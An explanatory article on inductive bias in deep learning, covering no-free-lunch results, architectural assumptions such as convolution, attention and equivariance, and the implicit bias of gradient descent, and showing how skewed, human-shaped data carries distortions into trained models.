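# Inductive bias in deep learning and how it carries human distortions into trained models

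## What is an inductive bias, and why does every learner need one?

An inductive bias is anything that makes a learning system favour one generalisation over others that fit its training data equally well. Every system that learns from examples has one, because a finite set of examples doesn't determine how to treat cases outside it. In deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses large neural networks, the bias comes from the network's structure, the training procedure and choices about data. People decide which cases to collect, what to record about them and how to label them, and the resulting examples often differ systematically from the world. The trained network's behaviour then depends on both the skewed examples and the biases from its structure and training procedure.

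### Learning from examples

CIFAR-10, a standard dataset for image classification, contains 60,000 small pictures, each labelled with one of ten classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks. A learner's *training set* is the set of labelled pictures it learns from. A neural network for this task is a function that takes in pixel values and outputs a class, using many adjustable numbers called weights. A *loss* measures how far the network's answers are from the correct labels. The simplest, zero-one loss, counts one for a wrong answer and zero for a correct one, but training normally uses a smoother measure. In *gradient descent*, a program works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss on the training set, makes those changes, and repeats this many thousands of times.

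Low loss on the training set is a means to *generalisation*, which is good performance on cases the learner has not met. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, set out the usual way to state the problem. We can compute a classifier's error rate on the training set but not its probability of misclassifying a new case, which depends on an unknown distribution, so theorists try to bound the gap between the two. The classical method is to restrict the learner to a small class of functions. Modern networks often generalise well without this restriction, even though they are *overparameterised*, meaning that they have so many weights that a great many different settings fit the training set perfectly.

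The theory also assumes that the training cases and the new cases are drawn independently from one distribution. Data are *representative* when cases appear in them in the same proportions as where the model will be used. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data the model receives in use. Sterkenburg and colleagues are interested in why a perfect fit to the training data does so little harm, and the single-distribution assumption is not in dispute for that question. When people have shaped the data, however, it is often the first assumption to fail.

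### What a model can express and what it prefers

In 1980, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave the standard definition of a bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from strict consistency with the examples. *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning* (Gordon and desJardins, 1995) quotes this definition and uses toy blocks to show why a learner needs a good bias. The learner has to work out which blocks stay put on a table. It sees a small blue cube that stays put and a small red sphere that rolls off. The rules "blue blocks are stable, red ones are not" and "cubes are stable, spheres are not" both fit these examples, but they give different predictions for a small blue sphere. Physics favours the second rule, but the two examples don't contain that information, so a learner that gives any answer about the blue sphere must get its preference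 from somewhere else.

Mitchell's definition covers two distinct properties of a model. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, call the first the model's support, which is the range of datasets it could produce under some setting of its weights. The second is how the model spreads its probability over that range before training, and they reserve the term "inductive biases" for this. The probabilities must add up to one, so a model that spreads them very evenly assigns little to any particular kind of problem. In their schematic comparison, a straight-line model has narrow support and cannot represent even a quadratic curve. A very large network without built-in structure can represent nearly anything but does not strongly favour any kind of dataset. A network designed for images also has wide support, but it places more of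 its probability on datasets that resemble labelled pictures.

A *hard* restriction rules some functions out, while a *soft* preference allows every function but favours some over others. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, explains the difference with polynomials. Allowing only straight lines is a hard restriction. The soft alternative allows powers of x up to, say, the fifteenth, and adds a penalty to the loss that grows with the power. The penalty is γʲwⱼ² for the weight wⱼ on xʲ, with γ greater than one. If the points lie on a line, that line is the perfect fit with the lowest penalty. If they curve, the model uses higher powers only as far as the data require. Wilson fitted three problems of varying complexity with a second-order polynomial, an unpenalised fifteenth-order one and a penalised fifteenth-order one. The penalised polynomial did as well as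 or better than the others at every training set size.

Wilson concludes that hard restrictions are unnecessary and arguably undesirable. The distinction between hard restrictions and soft preferences also matters when data are skewed. Contrary examples can override a soft preference but not a hard restriction, and they can do so only if someone has put them in the training set.

### Eight bowls of oatmeal

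A small example shows what a preference does. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) describes a learner that predicts whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from three yes-or-no features: whether it is hot, whether it is bright in colour and whether it reeks. These features give eight possible bowls. Suppose that six of them have labels, with 1 for tasty, and that the two hot, bright bowls do not. Four functions fit the six labels.

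| Bowl (hot, bright, reeking) | Known label | Function A | Function B | Function C | Function D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000, 001, 010, 011 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100, 101 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | none | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 111 | none | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In function A, the label equals the first bit, which means that hot oatmeal is tasty. In function D, oatmeal is tasty if it is hot and dull. Functions B and C have more complicated exceptions.

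Suppose a learner picks A. If A is true, the learner gets both unseen bowls right. If B or C is true, it gets one right, and if D is true, it gets neither. Averaged over the four possibilities, it is right half the time. The average is the same for a learner that picks B, C or D, and for one that tosses a coin. So a preference for "the label equals the first bit" settles the choice among the four functions, but it predicts both unseen bowls correctly only if the label really does equal the first bit.

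*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the general count for any number of inputs and labels. With n possible inputs, k possible labels and m inputs observed, exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the observations, and exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of them give each label at any unobserved input. In the oatmeal example, four functions fit, and two of them call any given unseen bowl tasty.

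### No free lunch

*The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) proves the best-known general result of this kind. Any two learning algorithms have the same average error on unseen cases when every possible target function is given equal weight. With two labels, that average is one half, the same as random guessing. By this measure, even cross-validation, the common practice of testing several algorithms on held-back data and keeping the best, does no better than anti-cross-validation, which keeps the worst.

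The theorem applies only to errors on inputs outside the training set, whereas most learning theory counts errors on all inputs. It holds for zero-one loss and similar measures, but Wolpert notes that some algorithms outperform others under quadratic loss, which squares the size of each error. It also assumes that an algorithm is a fixed rule from data to conclusions, with no other input, and that all target functions have equal weight.

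Critics have mostly objected to the equal weighting. It implies that someone who has seen a million 1s in a row should still give even odds on the next digit. Sterkenburg and Grünwald recount that early critics said this describes a random universe in which learning is impossible, and they add that Wolpert never justified the assumption. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, answers that the uniform average is a mathematical tool, not a belief about the world. He argues that an algorithm's success depends on how well it is "aligned" with the problems it meets, and that knowing only that real problems are not uniformly distributed is not enough to choose an algorithm.

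A weaker claim does not depend on the disputed average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald write that for any algorithm that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another such algorithm does well. This is enough to show that every learner of this kind has an inductive bias, and that the bias will be wrong for some situation.

Ebtekar and colleagues use the same count to show that a learner can't start without a bias and acquire one from earlier problems, because learning how to learn is itself a learning problem. They picture an endless population of creatures, each hard-wired with some function on the numbers 0 to 18. A creature survives the day if its function returns the day's number unchanged. After three days with the numbers 4, 8 and 11, every survivor's function returns those three unchanged. If the first population was a uniform sample of all functions, the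 survivors do no better than chance on day four, so selection can only strengthen a preference that the population already has.

Actual networks favour simple functions even before training. Trained networks have a related tendency, called *simplicity bias*, to settle on simple functions before, or instead of, complex ones. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reviews several lines of work on networks with yes-or-no inputs, like those in the oatmeal example, and all of them point to a built-in preference for simple functions. This preference disappears in what physicists call the chaotic limit, where an untrained network is equally likely to compute any function. A network in that limit would be the learner without preferences that the theorem describes.

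### One broad bias for many problems

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that each problem does not need its own learner, even though every learner fails on some problems. They use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. Almost all of the datasets in Wolpert's uniform average are incompressible, meaning that no program much shorter than the data will reproduce them. Real data are more compressible. An ordinary compression program shrank a large collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes, but the same collection in shuffled order only to 837. If real problems share this kind of structure and networks are biased towards it, one broad bias can work for many of them.

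For evidence about the networks, they took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks, and turned each row into an image with one pixel per column. They then trained a small image network on these images. Its built-in assumptions about neighbouring pixels make no sense for a table, but it still predicted the labels well. They also computed an upper bound on its error, which is lower the more compactly the trained network can be described. The bound was close to the measured error, and they conclude that a preference for compressible solutions accounts for nearly all of the success. The experiment shows that an image network's bias reaches well beyond images. They did not compare the network with methods designed for tables, so the experiment does not show how much the mismatch reduced accuracy.

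The second experiment used untrained versions of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Goldblum and colleagues generated a million sequences of ten binary symbols, each from a new set of random weights, and repetitive sequences appeared far more often than they would by chance. With sequences of 100 symbols, the untrained models preferred simple sequences only very slightly. The complexity score, in effect the length of the block that repeats, averaged 98.4 for coin tosses and 98.0 for the untrained models. After training on text, it fell to 60.8 for the smallest version and 46.3 for the largest. Most of the trained models' preference for simple sequences therefore came from the training text, which was largely written by people.

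Goldblum and colleagues write that the theorems "should play no part" in discussions of how to build models. Wolpert has replied to earlier arguments of the same type that they assume a prior in favour of short programs and then find that some algorithms do better under it, which the theorem allows. The two sides largely agree on the mathematics but disagree on the empirical question of whether the problems people care about share enough structure. Goldblum and colleagues concede that no proof can settle that question for all datasets.

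Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the length of a description depends on the language used, so any preference counts as a preference for simplicity in some language. In a language with a single word for "hot and dull", function D has a shorter description than function A. The error ceiling does not resolve this problem, because a ceiling of that form holds for any preference fixed in advance. Sterkenburg and colleagues object more generally that the label "simplicity" makes a substantive assumption about the world look like a familiar rule of method. They also suggest that data may be simple partly because of how people classify, collect and collate them. CIFAR-10, for example, has ten clear-cut classes because people chose them. To that extent, a network that favours simple labellings matches the habits of the people who made the dataset, which does not show that it also matches the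 world.

### Four meanings of "bias"

The word "bias" has other senses, and discussions of skewed data often switch between them. In statistics, bias is the gap between a learner's average prediction, taken over many possible training sets, and the true value. In *Bayesian models as tools for exploring inductive biases*, Griffiths shows how this differs from inductive bias by drawing 100 samples of ten noisy points from a quadratic curve and fitting each sample with a straight line, a quadratic and an eighth-degree polynomial. The lines missed the true curve in the same way each time, which is high statistical bias. The eighth-degree curves were close to it on average but varied widely from sample to sample. If the true curve had been a line, the straight-line learner would have had low statistical bias but the same inductive bias, since it fits a line whatever the truth is.

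Cognitive bias is a systematic departure from ideally rational judgement in people, such as the tendency to give more weight to whatever comes easily to mind. Social bias is unequal treatment of people from different groups, such as "racial bias" or "gender bias". Waters and Honenberger (2024), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, propose that all such uses of "bias" refer to a broken symmetry, and that anyone who alleges a bias should state which symmetry is broken and why breaking it is good or bad. This advice is sound because not every bias is bad. Every learner needs an inductive bias. A cognitive bias can be a useful shortcut for a person in a hurry, and unequal treatment is sometimes right, when group membership is actually relevant to the decision.

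The four kinds of bias can also contribute to one another. An annotator's cognitive bias may affect the labels in a training set. An inductive bias then determines how the network extends those labels to new cases. If its predictions are consistently wrong in one direction, they have a statistical bias, and if the errors fall mainly on one group of people, the result is a social bias.

### How a necessary bias carries a distortion

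A *human-induced distortion* is a systematic difference between the training data and the world, caused by what people chose, noticed, recorded, labelled or preferred. The oatmeal example shows two ways such a distortion can enter a model. Suppose hot oatmeal is always tasty, so function A is true, but the taster dislikes bright food and marks both hot, bright bowls as bad. All eight bowls now have labels, and only function D fits them. Any learner that fits its data perfectly will reproduce the taster's dislike, whatever its inductive bias.

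If the taster never tries the hot, bright bowls and leaves them out of the record, the remaining labels are all correct, and the only distortion is the missing bowls. The learner's inductive bias then determines how it classifies those bowls. A learner that prefers "the label equals the first bit" classifies them correctly, while one that prefers function D classifies them as bad.

A preference that helps in one setting can hurt in another. Suppose the blocks come from a toymaker who paints every cube blue and every sphere red. A learner that favours colour over shape will then predict stability from colour. This is a *shortcut*, a rule that works on the training data but relies on a different property from the one the learner's designers had in mind. The learner needed some preference to answer at all, and a preference for colour would have helped it sort ripe fruit from unripe. An ordinary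 test, using more blocks from the same toymaker, would not expose the mistake, because those cubes would also be blue and those spheres red, so the colour rule would get every one right.

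## What does a network's architecture assume?

A network's architecture is the arrangement of its layers and connections, which designers fix before training starts. It carries assumptions about the data because it makes some functions easy to represent and others hard or impossible. In *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018) identify these assumptions by asking which inputs a layer combines and where it reuses weights.

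In a *fully connected* layer, a separate weight connects each input to each output. This design assumes almost nothing about how the inputs relate to one another. If someone scrambled the pixels of every image in a dataset in the same way, a fully connected network would learn just as well from the scrambled images.

### Convolution and the parameter count

A *convolutional* layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across an image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values under them and adds up the results. These sums form a new grid called a feature map. The design assumes that nearby pixels matter together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Both assumptions suit photographs. Battaglia and colleagues note that neighbouring pixels vary together more than distant ones do, and that an image's statistics are mostly the same from one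 region to another.

The saving in parameters is large. For example, a 32×32 colour image has 3,072 input numbers, and a layer that turns it into 64 feature maps of the same size has 65,536 output numbers. Each output also needs one added constant.

| Type of layer | Parameters per output | Separate sets of parameters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 3,072 + 1 | 65,536 | 201,392,128 |
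| Local 3×3 patches, no sharing | 27 + 1 | 65,536 | 1,835,008 |
| Convolutional, 3×3 filters | 27 + 1 | 64 | 1,792 |

Restricting each output to a 3×3 patch in three colours cuts the number of weights by a factor of about 110. Using the same filter at all 1,024 positions cuts it by a further factor of 1,024.

*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) describes a convolutional layer as a special case of a fully connected one. The fully connected layer can compute everything the convolutional layer can, so the convolutional layer has fewer parameters only because it rules some functions out. Locality means each output depends only on nearby pixels, so the layer can't check whether the left and right edges of a picture match. Weight sharing means the layer treats a pattern the same way everywhere, so it can't detect horizontal lines only in the top half.

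Adding layers weakens the restriction to small patches. Two 3×3 layers together cover a 5×5 patch, and fifteen cover a 31×31 patch. The stacked layers still apply the same computation at every position, except near the borders, where the filter extends past the edge of the image.

### Learning from a single image

In *Identity Crisis*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019) trained networks to output whatever image they were given, using a single training image, a handwritten 7 measuring 28×28 pixels. Two simple rules, copying the input and always drawing the same 7, fit this example perfectly. Every architecture in the study could represent the copying rule, and the trained networks all reproduced the 7, so their different answers on new images came from their inductive biases.

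Zhang and colleagues proved that a fully connected network with one layer reproduces the part of a new image that resembles the 7 and turns the rest into random noise left over from its initial weights. Deeper fully connected networks tended to draw the 7 whatever the input. Convolutional networks of up to about five layers copied new images fairly accurately, those of intermediate depth produced outlines of the input, and those with twenty layers drew the 7.

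A shallow convolutional network can learn to copy images from a single example because it has few weights and many patches to train on. A single fully connected layer has 784 × 784 = 614,656 weights here, and the image provides only 784 equations to determine them. A 5×5 filter has 25 weights, and the same image contains 784 overlapping patches, each of which works as a training example. Zhang and colleagues proved that a one-layer convolutional network will learn the copying rule if the patches are varied enough. Larger filters made the outputs blurrier, and filters big enough to cover the whole image pushed the network towards drawing the 7 it was trained on.

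The twenty-layer result shows that a list of an architecture's assumptions doesn't fully predict what a network will learn. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in an image, which makes a fixed 7 awkward to produce. The trained network produced it by growing the digit inwards from the image borders over many layers. In purely linear, fully connected networks, several layers can represent essentially the same functions as one, yet after training the deep network output the constant 7 and the single layer output noise. What a network tends to learn therefore depends on how training proceeds in its architecture, as well as on which functions the architecture can represent.

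Zhang and colleagues also trained three networks on 60,000 digits. All three copied new digits well, but only the convolutional one, which had twenty layers, came close to copying other kinds of image. More data had moved it from the constant rule to the copying rule, but had not done this for the fully connected networks. Testing on more digits would not have exposed the difference. Copying is a favourable task for convolution because the correct rule is local and the same everywhere, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other problems.

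### Recurrence and graphs

A *recurrent* network processes a sequence one step at a time. It stores a set of numbers, the hidden state, and uses the same function at each step to combine this state with the new input and produce the next state. The design assumes that order matters and that the same update rule applies throughout the sequence. It also makes recent inputs easier to use than old ones, because information about an input has to pass through every later update. If each step multiplies the trace of an earlier input by 0.9, about half a per cent of it remains after 50 steps.

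This problem persists in state space models, a newer family of recurrent designs. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* (2025), their memory either fades exponentially or becomes so smooth that different inputs are hard to tell apart. With its default settings, Mamba, a well-known model of this kind, had trouble retrieving items from long sequences. The paper proposes fixing one multiplier at 1, so that its part of the memory never fades, and another at 0.

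A *graph network* works on nodes, such as planets, and on edges that join related pairs. It applies one function to every edge and another to every node, and it combines the inputs to each node with an operation such as a sum, so the order of the nodes makes no difference. In the worst case, a fully connected network would have to learn separately about each of the 40,320 orders in which eight planets can be listed.

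In a graph network, the edges are part of the input, and a missing edge encodes the assumption that two nodes do not affect each other directly. Battaglia and colleagues give the example of a modeller who simplifies a solar system by ignoring the gravitational pull between moons of different planets. If that pull matters, the error comes from a person's decision about which relations to record, which the architecture then enforces.

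### Attention and position

The *transformer*, the architecture behind current language models, divides text into tokens (words or pieces of words). Its central operation, *attention*, replaces each token's representation with a weighted average of information from the tokens in the text. The weights depend on how well the tokens' contents match. This calculation does not use position, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would produce the same three representations in a different order. Designers therefore add a *position encoding*, which marks where each token stands or how far apart two tokens are.

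Transformers for images also need position information added. The first vision transformers cut a picture into patches and treated them as a sequence. *Do Transformers Understand Ancient Roman Coin Motifs Better than CNNs?* (2026) notes that numbering the patches in a single line worked about as well as giving their rows and columns, because the network learned the spatial arrangement from data.

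A model with no built-in preference for nearby tokens can be at a disadvantage when data are scarce. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) added a fixed preference for recent tokens to a language model with about 14 million parameters. The model learned language better but became worse at predicting how long people take to read words.

### Why transformers favour some positions

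Most language models also use a *causal mask*, which lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The mask is necessary for a model that learns to predict the next token, but over several layers it gives early tokens extra influence. Suppose a text has three tokens, and each gives equal weight to every token it can draw on. The table shows how much each token contributes to the final representation of the third.

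| Network | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Two layers | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Two layers with residual connections | 32% | 24% | 44% |

In the second layer, the third token draws on representations that already contain the first token, so the first token counts several times. A *residual connection* passes a token's existing representation to the next layer and adds the result of attention to it. In the last row, the existing representation and the result of attention each contribute half. The final token then keeps much of its own information, and the middle token has the least influence.

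Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that without residual connections the first token's share of influence approaches 100% as layers are added. Position encodings that weaken attention with distance counteract this. For an encoding with decay rate m and a network of t layers, they found the most influential token about t/(eᵐ − 1) tokens back. With ten layers, that is about 95 tokens for a decay rate of 0.1 and 15 for a rate of 0.5. The rotary encoding in many current models has a similar but weaker effect.

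In real models, influence does not collapse onto the first token. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues attribute this to residual connections whose strength varies by layer in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026). They measured that strength in trained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters and used it to predict how much each position influences the output. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average distance between predicted and measured influence was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for the theory without residual connections. Influence often followed a U shape across positions, with the lowest values in the middle.

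Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, found the same U-shape in untrained networks. In an untrained 24-layer version of the language model Qwen2, the profile was almost identical with and without rotary encoding. The trained version still had the U-shape, with added spikes at the boundaries between documents.

These profiles resemble a known weakness called "lost in the middle", in which language models use information at the beginning or end of a long prompt better than information in between. The resemblance suggests a connection, but Chowdhury and Herasimchyk et al. both measured how much the output responds to small changes in each token, not how accurately the model retrieves information. Neither showed that the U-shape causes retrieval errors.

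Wu and colleagues measured retrieval in small attention-only networks that had to find a matching item among eight. When the correct items were spread evenly across positions in training, deeper networks favoured early positions. They then skewed the training data so that the correct item was always first or last. Networks with position encodings learned to favour both ends and did worse in the middle. A network with only a causal mask learned to favour the first position but not the last. The data favoured both ends equally, so the architecture determined whether a network learned one preference or both.

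### Does built-in structure pay at scale?

The usual argument against strong assumptions is that they help when data are scarce but become unnecessary when data are plentiful. The best-known evidence for this is the original vision transformer work of 2020. *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025) reports that a convolutional network did better after pretraining on smaller image collections, but the transformer overtook it as the collections grew. The original team concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive biases" (quoted in *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper*, 2025). A second team soon trained vision transformers on much less data, but used a convolutional network as a teacher, so the transformers may have learned some of the convolutional bias from the teacher's outputs.

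Convolutional networks and vision transformers can behave alike when they are trained on the same data. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) tested networks trained on ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of photographs, on a task that requires joining separate visual elements into contours. The convolutional networks scored 32.49% on average and the vision transformers 31.24%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

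Recent work on molecules gives stronger support for building structure into a network. If a molecule turns, the forces on its atoms turn with it. An *equivariant* network guarantees this relationship by design. An unconstrained network has to learn it, usually by training on rotated copies of the data, a form of *data augmentation*. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) studied colliding rigid bodies and found that augmentation could close the gap in data efficiency if training went on long enough, but that equivariant models still performed better at every computing budget they tried.

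In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) measured how quickly error falls as computation grows. They trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecular samples and fitted the error to a constant times C^−γ, where C is the amount of computation. The exponent γ was 0.142 for the unconstrained network and 0.403 for the one with the most detailed rotational structure. Ten times the computation therefore cut the unconstrained network's error by about 28% and the other's by about 60%, so the gap widened with scale. Neither augmentation nor an added penalty for breaking the symmetry improved the unconstrained network's exponent.

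The four networks differ in more than symmetry, so it is hard to credit the whole gap to symmetry alone. Adding finer rotational detail to the best network also raised its exponent, which helps because that comparison stays within one design. But each model had to fit on a single graphics processor, and the study covered one task. *Zatom-1* (2026) also reports a benefit from equivariance, as an equivariant counterpart of its own architecture learned faster and reached higher validation scores. Opinion in molecular modelling had by then moved against equivariance, following the success of AlphaFold 3, a protein-structure model without it.

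Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties*, report the best recent evidence for unconstrained models. Their transformer learned rotational behaviour from augmented data. It matched or beat published reference models at predicting properties such as electron densities and magnetic shielding, and it needed less compute to run. Larger versions were more accurate and came closer to exact rotational symmetry. This does not contradict the scaling result, because they compared finished models and did not measure how error falls with training compute. An unconstrained model can be the better choice today even if an equivariant one would gain more from further training.

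The evidence does not support a general rule that scale makes built-in structure unnecessary, and the type of assumption probably matters. Rotational symmetry is exact in physics, so more data will never contradict it, whereas the assumptions of convolution hold only roughly for photographs, where skies, for example, are usually at the top. Building in an exact symmetry also protects against one kind of skewed data. If every molecule in a training set had the same orientation, an equivariant network would still handle rotated ones. An unconstrained network would do so reliably only if someone noticed the problem and added rotated copies.

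### A false assumption in gold

Equivariant networks can also rest on false assumptions. Many describe an atom's surroundings using angular patterns. Low-order patterns record, for example, whether the neighbours lie more to one side, and higher orders record finer detail. The computation required rises steeply with the order, so designers usually use only the low orders and rebuild the finer detail by multiplying those patterns together. This assumes that the low-order patterns contain enough information.

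In a perfect gold crystal, the neighbours of each atom are arranged so symmetrically that every directional pattern below the fourth order is exactly zero. Multiplying these patterns together also gives zero, so a network that stops at the third order has no information about how the crystal is oriented. Since its outputs must rotate with its inputs, it has to predict zero for every quantity that depends on direction.

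Abbott and colleagues tested MACE, a widely used equivariant network, on gold crystals with slightly displaced atoms. The displacements made the low-order patterns small instead of zero. They trained each model on one 64-atom structure to predict electronic quantities up to the sixth order, then tested it on 99 others. Models with too few patterns could not fit the highest-order quantities even on the training structure. When products of low-order patterns reached the required order, the models fitted the training structure, but on new structures they often did no better than predicting zero. The models both fitted and predicted quantities well only when these were within the range of the original patterns. More examples would not help with an exactly symmetrical crystal, because the architecture discards the necessary information before any learned weight can use it.

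## Which solution does training pick when many fit the data?

An architecture rules out some functions but usually leaves many that fit the training data perfectly, and the training algorithm has to end at one of them. Its tendency to reach some of these functions rather than others, when no explicit penalty causes it, is the *optimiser's implicit bias*. This bias appears even in a model with two weights.

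### One example and two weights

Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and is trained on a single example with inputs (1, 2) and target 5. Every pair of weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits perfectly, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (0, 2.5). With the squared-error loss ½(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)², the gradient is the prediction error multiplied by the input (1, 2), so gradient descent can only move the weights along that direction. Starting from (0, 0) with a step size of 0.1, the weights move to (0.5, 1), then (0.75, 1.5), and eventually converge to (1, 2).

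(1, 2) has the smallest norm of all the perfect fits, where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Its norm is 2.24, compared with 2.5 for (0, 2.5) and 5 for (5, 0). The perfect fits form a straight line at right angles to the direction (1, 2), so a path from the origin in that direction meets the line at the point nearest the origin. The loss doesn't include the norm. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) point out in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the same result holds for any least-squares problem with many perfect fits.

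The starting point matters too. If the weights start at (3, 0), the first prediction is 3, and adding 0.4 × (1, 2) to the weights raises it to 5, so training ends at (3.4, 0.8). Gradient descent finds the fit nearest to where it started, and in this model the influence of the starting weights never fades. In deep networks, the noise and finite size of real training steps may partly erase that influence, according to *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026).

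At the solution (1, 2), the second input supplies 4 of the 5 units of prediction because its value is larger, though the example gives no reason to trust it more. If the person who recorded the data had measured the second input in units twice as big, the example would have been (1, 1), training would have ended at (2.5, 2.5), and each input would have supplied half. For a new case where the first input is 1 and the second is 0, the original model predicts 1 and the model trained on the rescaled data predicts 2.5.

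With more examples, each step is a weighted sum of the training inputs. So if a feature is zero in every example, its weight keeps its starting value, however important the feature is in the world.

### The widest margin

Classifiers usually train on a loss that never reaches zero. For the logistic loss, an example contributes log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the model's score for the correct class, so a higher score always lowers the loss. If a straight boundary can separate the two classes, gradient descent makes the weights grow without limit, and only their direction affects the classification. Soudry and colleagues proved that this direction approaches that of the *maximum-margin* boundary, the one farthest from the nearest training examples.

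This happens because each example's pull on the weights is roughly e⁻ᵐ, where m is its score. If two examples have scores of 10 and 12, the one with the lower score pulls about 7 times as hard. Once the weights have doubled, the scores are 20 and 24, and the ratio is about 55. In the end, only the examples nearest the boundary affect the limit. Extra copies of an example do not change it, which is one reason giving rare cases more weight can fail to move the final boundary. If (1, 2) is the only example, the limiting direction is (1, 2) again, and the larger input still supplies four fifths of the score.

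The theorem holds for a linear model when a straight boundary can separate the classes, the step size is below a threshold set by the data, and the loss is smooth and decreasing with an exponential tail. Unlike in the regression example, the starting weights do not affect the limit. Convergence is slow, however. After t steps the margin falls short of its maximum by an amount proportional to 1/log t, while the loss falls as 1/t. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss about a thousandfold but only halves the shortfall in the margin. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this slow convergence is why further training can improve a classifier that already makes no training errors.

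A wide margin helps because standard bounds guarantee a low error rate for boundaries that have one, as *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains. Those bounds do not cover distribution shift. *Position* (2026) recounts that Lyu and Li extended the theorem in 2020 to deep networks in which multiplying all the weights by a factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor. They also observed margins increasing during training on small image datasets. The extension is weaker than the original theorem because it may leave several candidate solutions instead of one, as Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues note in *The Rich and the Simple* (2025).

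### What counts as simple

Theories of simplicity bias do not all mean the same thing by "simple". Three accounts have been especially influential.

| Account | What counts as a simple function | Where the preference comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral bias | Its output changes slowly as the input changes | Training fits slow changes first |
| Parameter–function map | Its full list of outputs compresses well | Random weights produce such functions far more often |
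| Saddle-to-saddle dynamics | A network with few units can compute it | Training brings units into use in stages |

**Spectral bias.** Any curve can be broken down into waves of different frequencies, and networks tend to fit the low frequencies first. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) reports experiments in which networks learned a sum of ten sine waves from the slowest to the fastest, even when the fastest had ten times the amplitude of the slowest. *Spectral methods* (2026) describes an explanation that works for certain architectures. In these architectures, the error splits into patterns that each shrink at their own rate. If one pattern has a rate of 1 and another 0.01, then after 5 units of time less than 1% of the first pattern remains, but 95% of the second does.

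In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) found the same tendency in modern image classifiers. Changes to training that improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to produce functions that varied faster overall but more slowly near the examples of each class, so a lower frequency is not better everywhere.

Spectral bias also affects a network's predictions where it has no training data. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) shows networks filling a gap in the training data with a slowly varying curve. If people left a group of cases out of a dataset, a network with this tendency will make predictions for them by smoothly extending the pattern in the cases around them. This works when the missing cases resemble their neighbours but not when they differ sharply from them.

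The **parameter–function map** takes each setting of a network's weights to the function the network then computes. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, studied it in a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs. These inputs have 128 possible combinations, so each function is a list of 128 zeros and ones, and there are about 3 × 10³⁸ such lists. They drew random weights up to ten billion times. If all functions were equally likely, a repeat would be extremely improbable, but some functions appeared again and again. All the frequent ones had low Lempel-Ziv complexity, which means a standard compression method could shorten their lists considerably.

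This preference has to be very strong to be useful, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* tests how strong it must be by varying the size of the random starting weights and the *activation function*, the fixed curve that each unit applies to its weighted sum of inputs. The most common activation function, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The experiment used the S-shaped tanh function instead, because larger starting weights weaken the preference in tanh networks.

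When the starting weights had a standard deviation of 1, the preference for simple functions almost exactly cancelled the increase in the number of functions as complexity grew. With a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but complex ones dominated because there were so many more of them. After training on 64 of the 128 inputs, the network with a standard deviation of 1, which had the stronger preference for simplicity, made clearly fewer errors on the rest when the true function was simple, but neither network did well when it was very complex.

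*Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2018) proved a related result for very wide networks with random weights, using a different measure of simplicity. In the paper's simulations, about a third of the input bits had to flip at random before the network's classification changed. For a function picked uniformly from all possible functions, two flips are enough on average.

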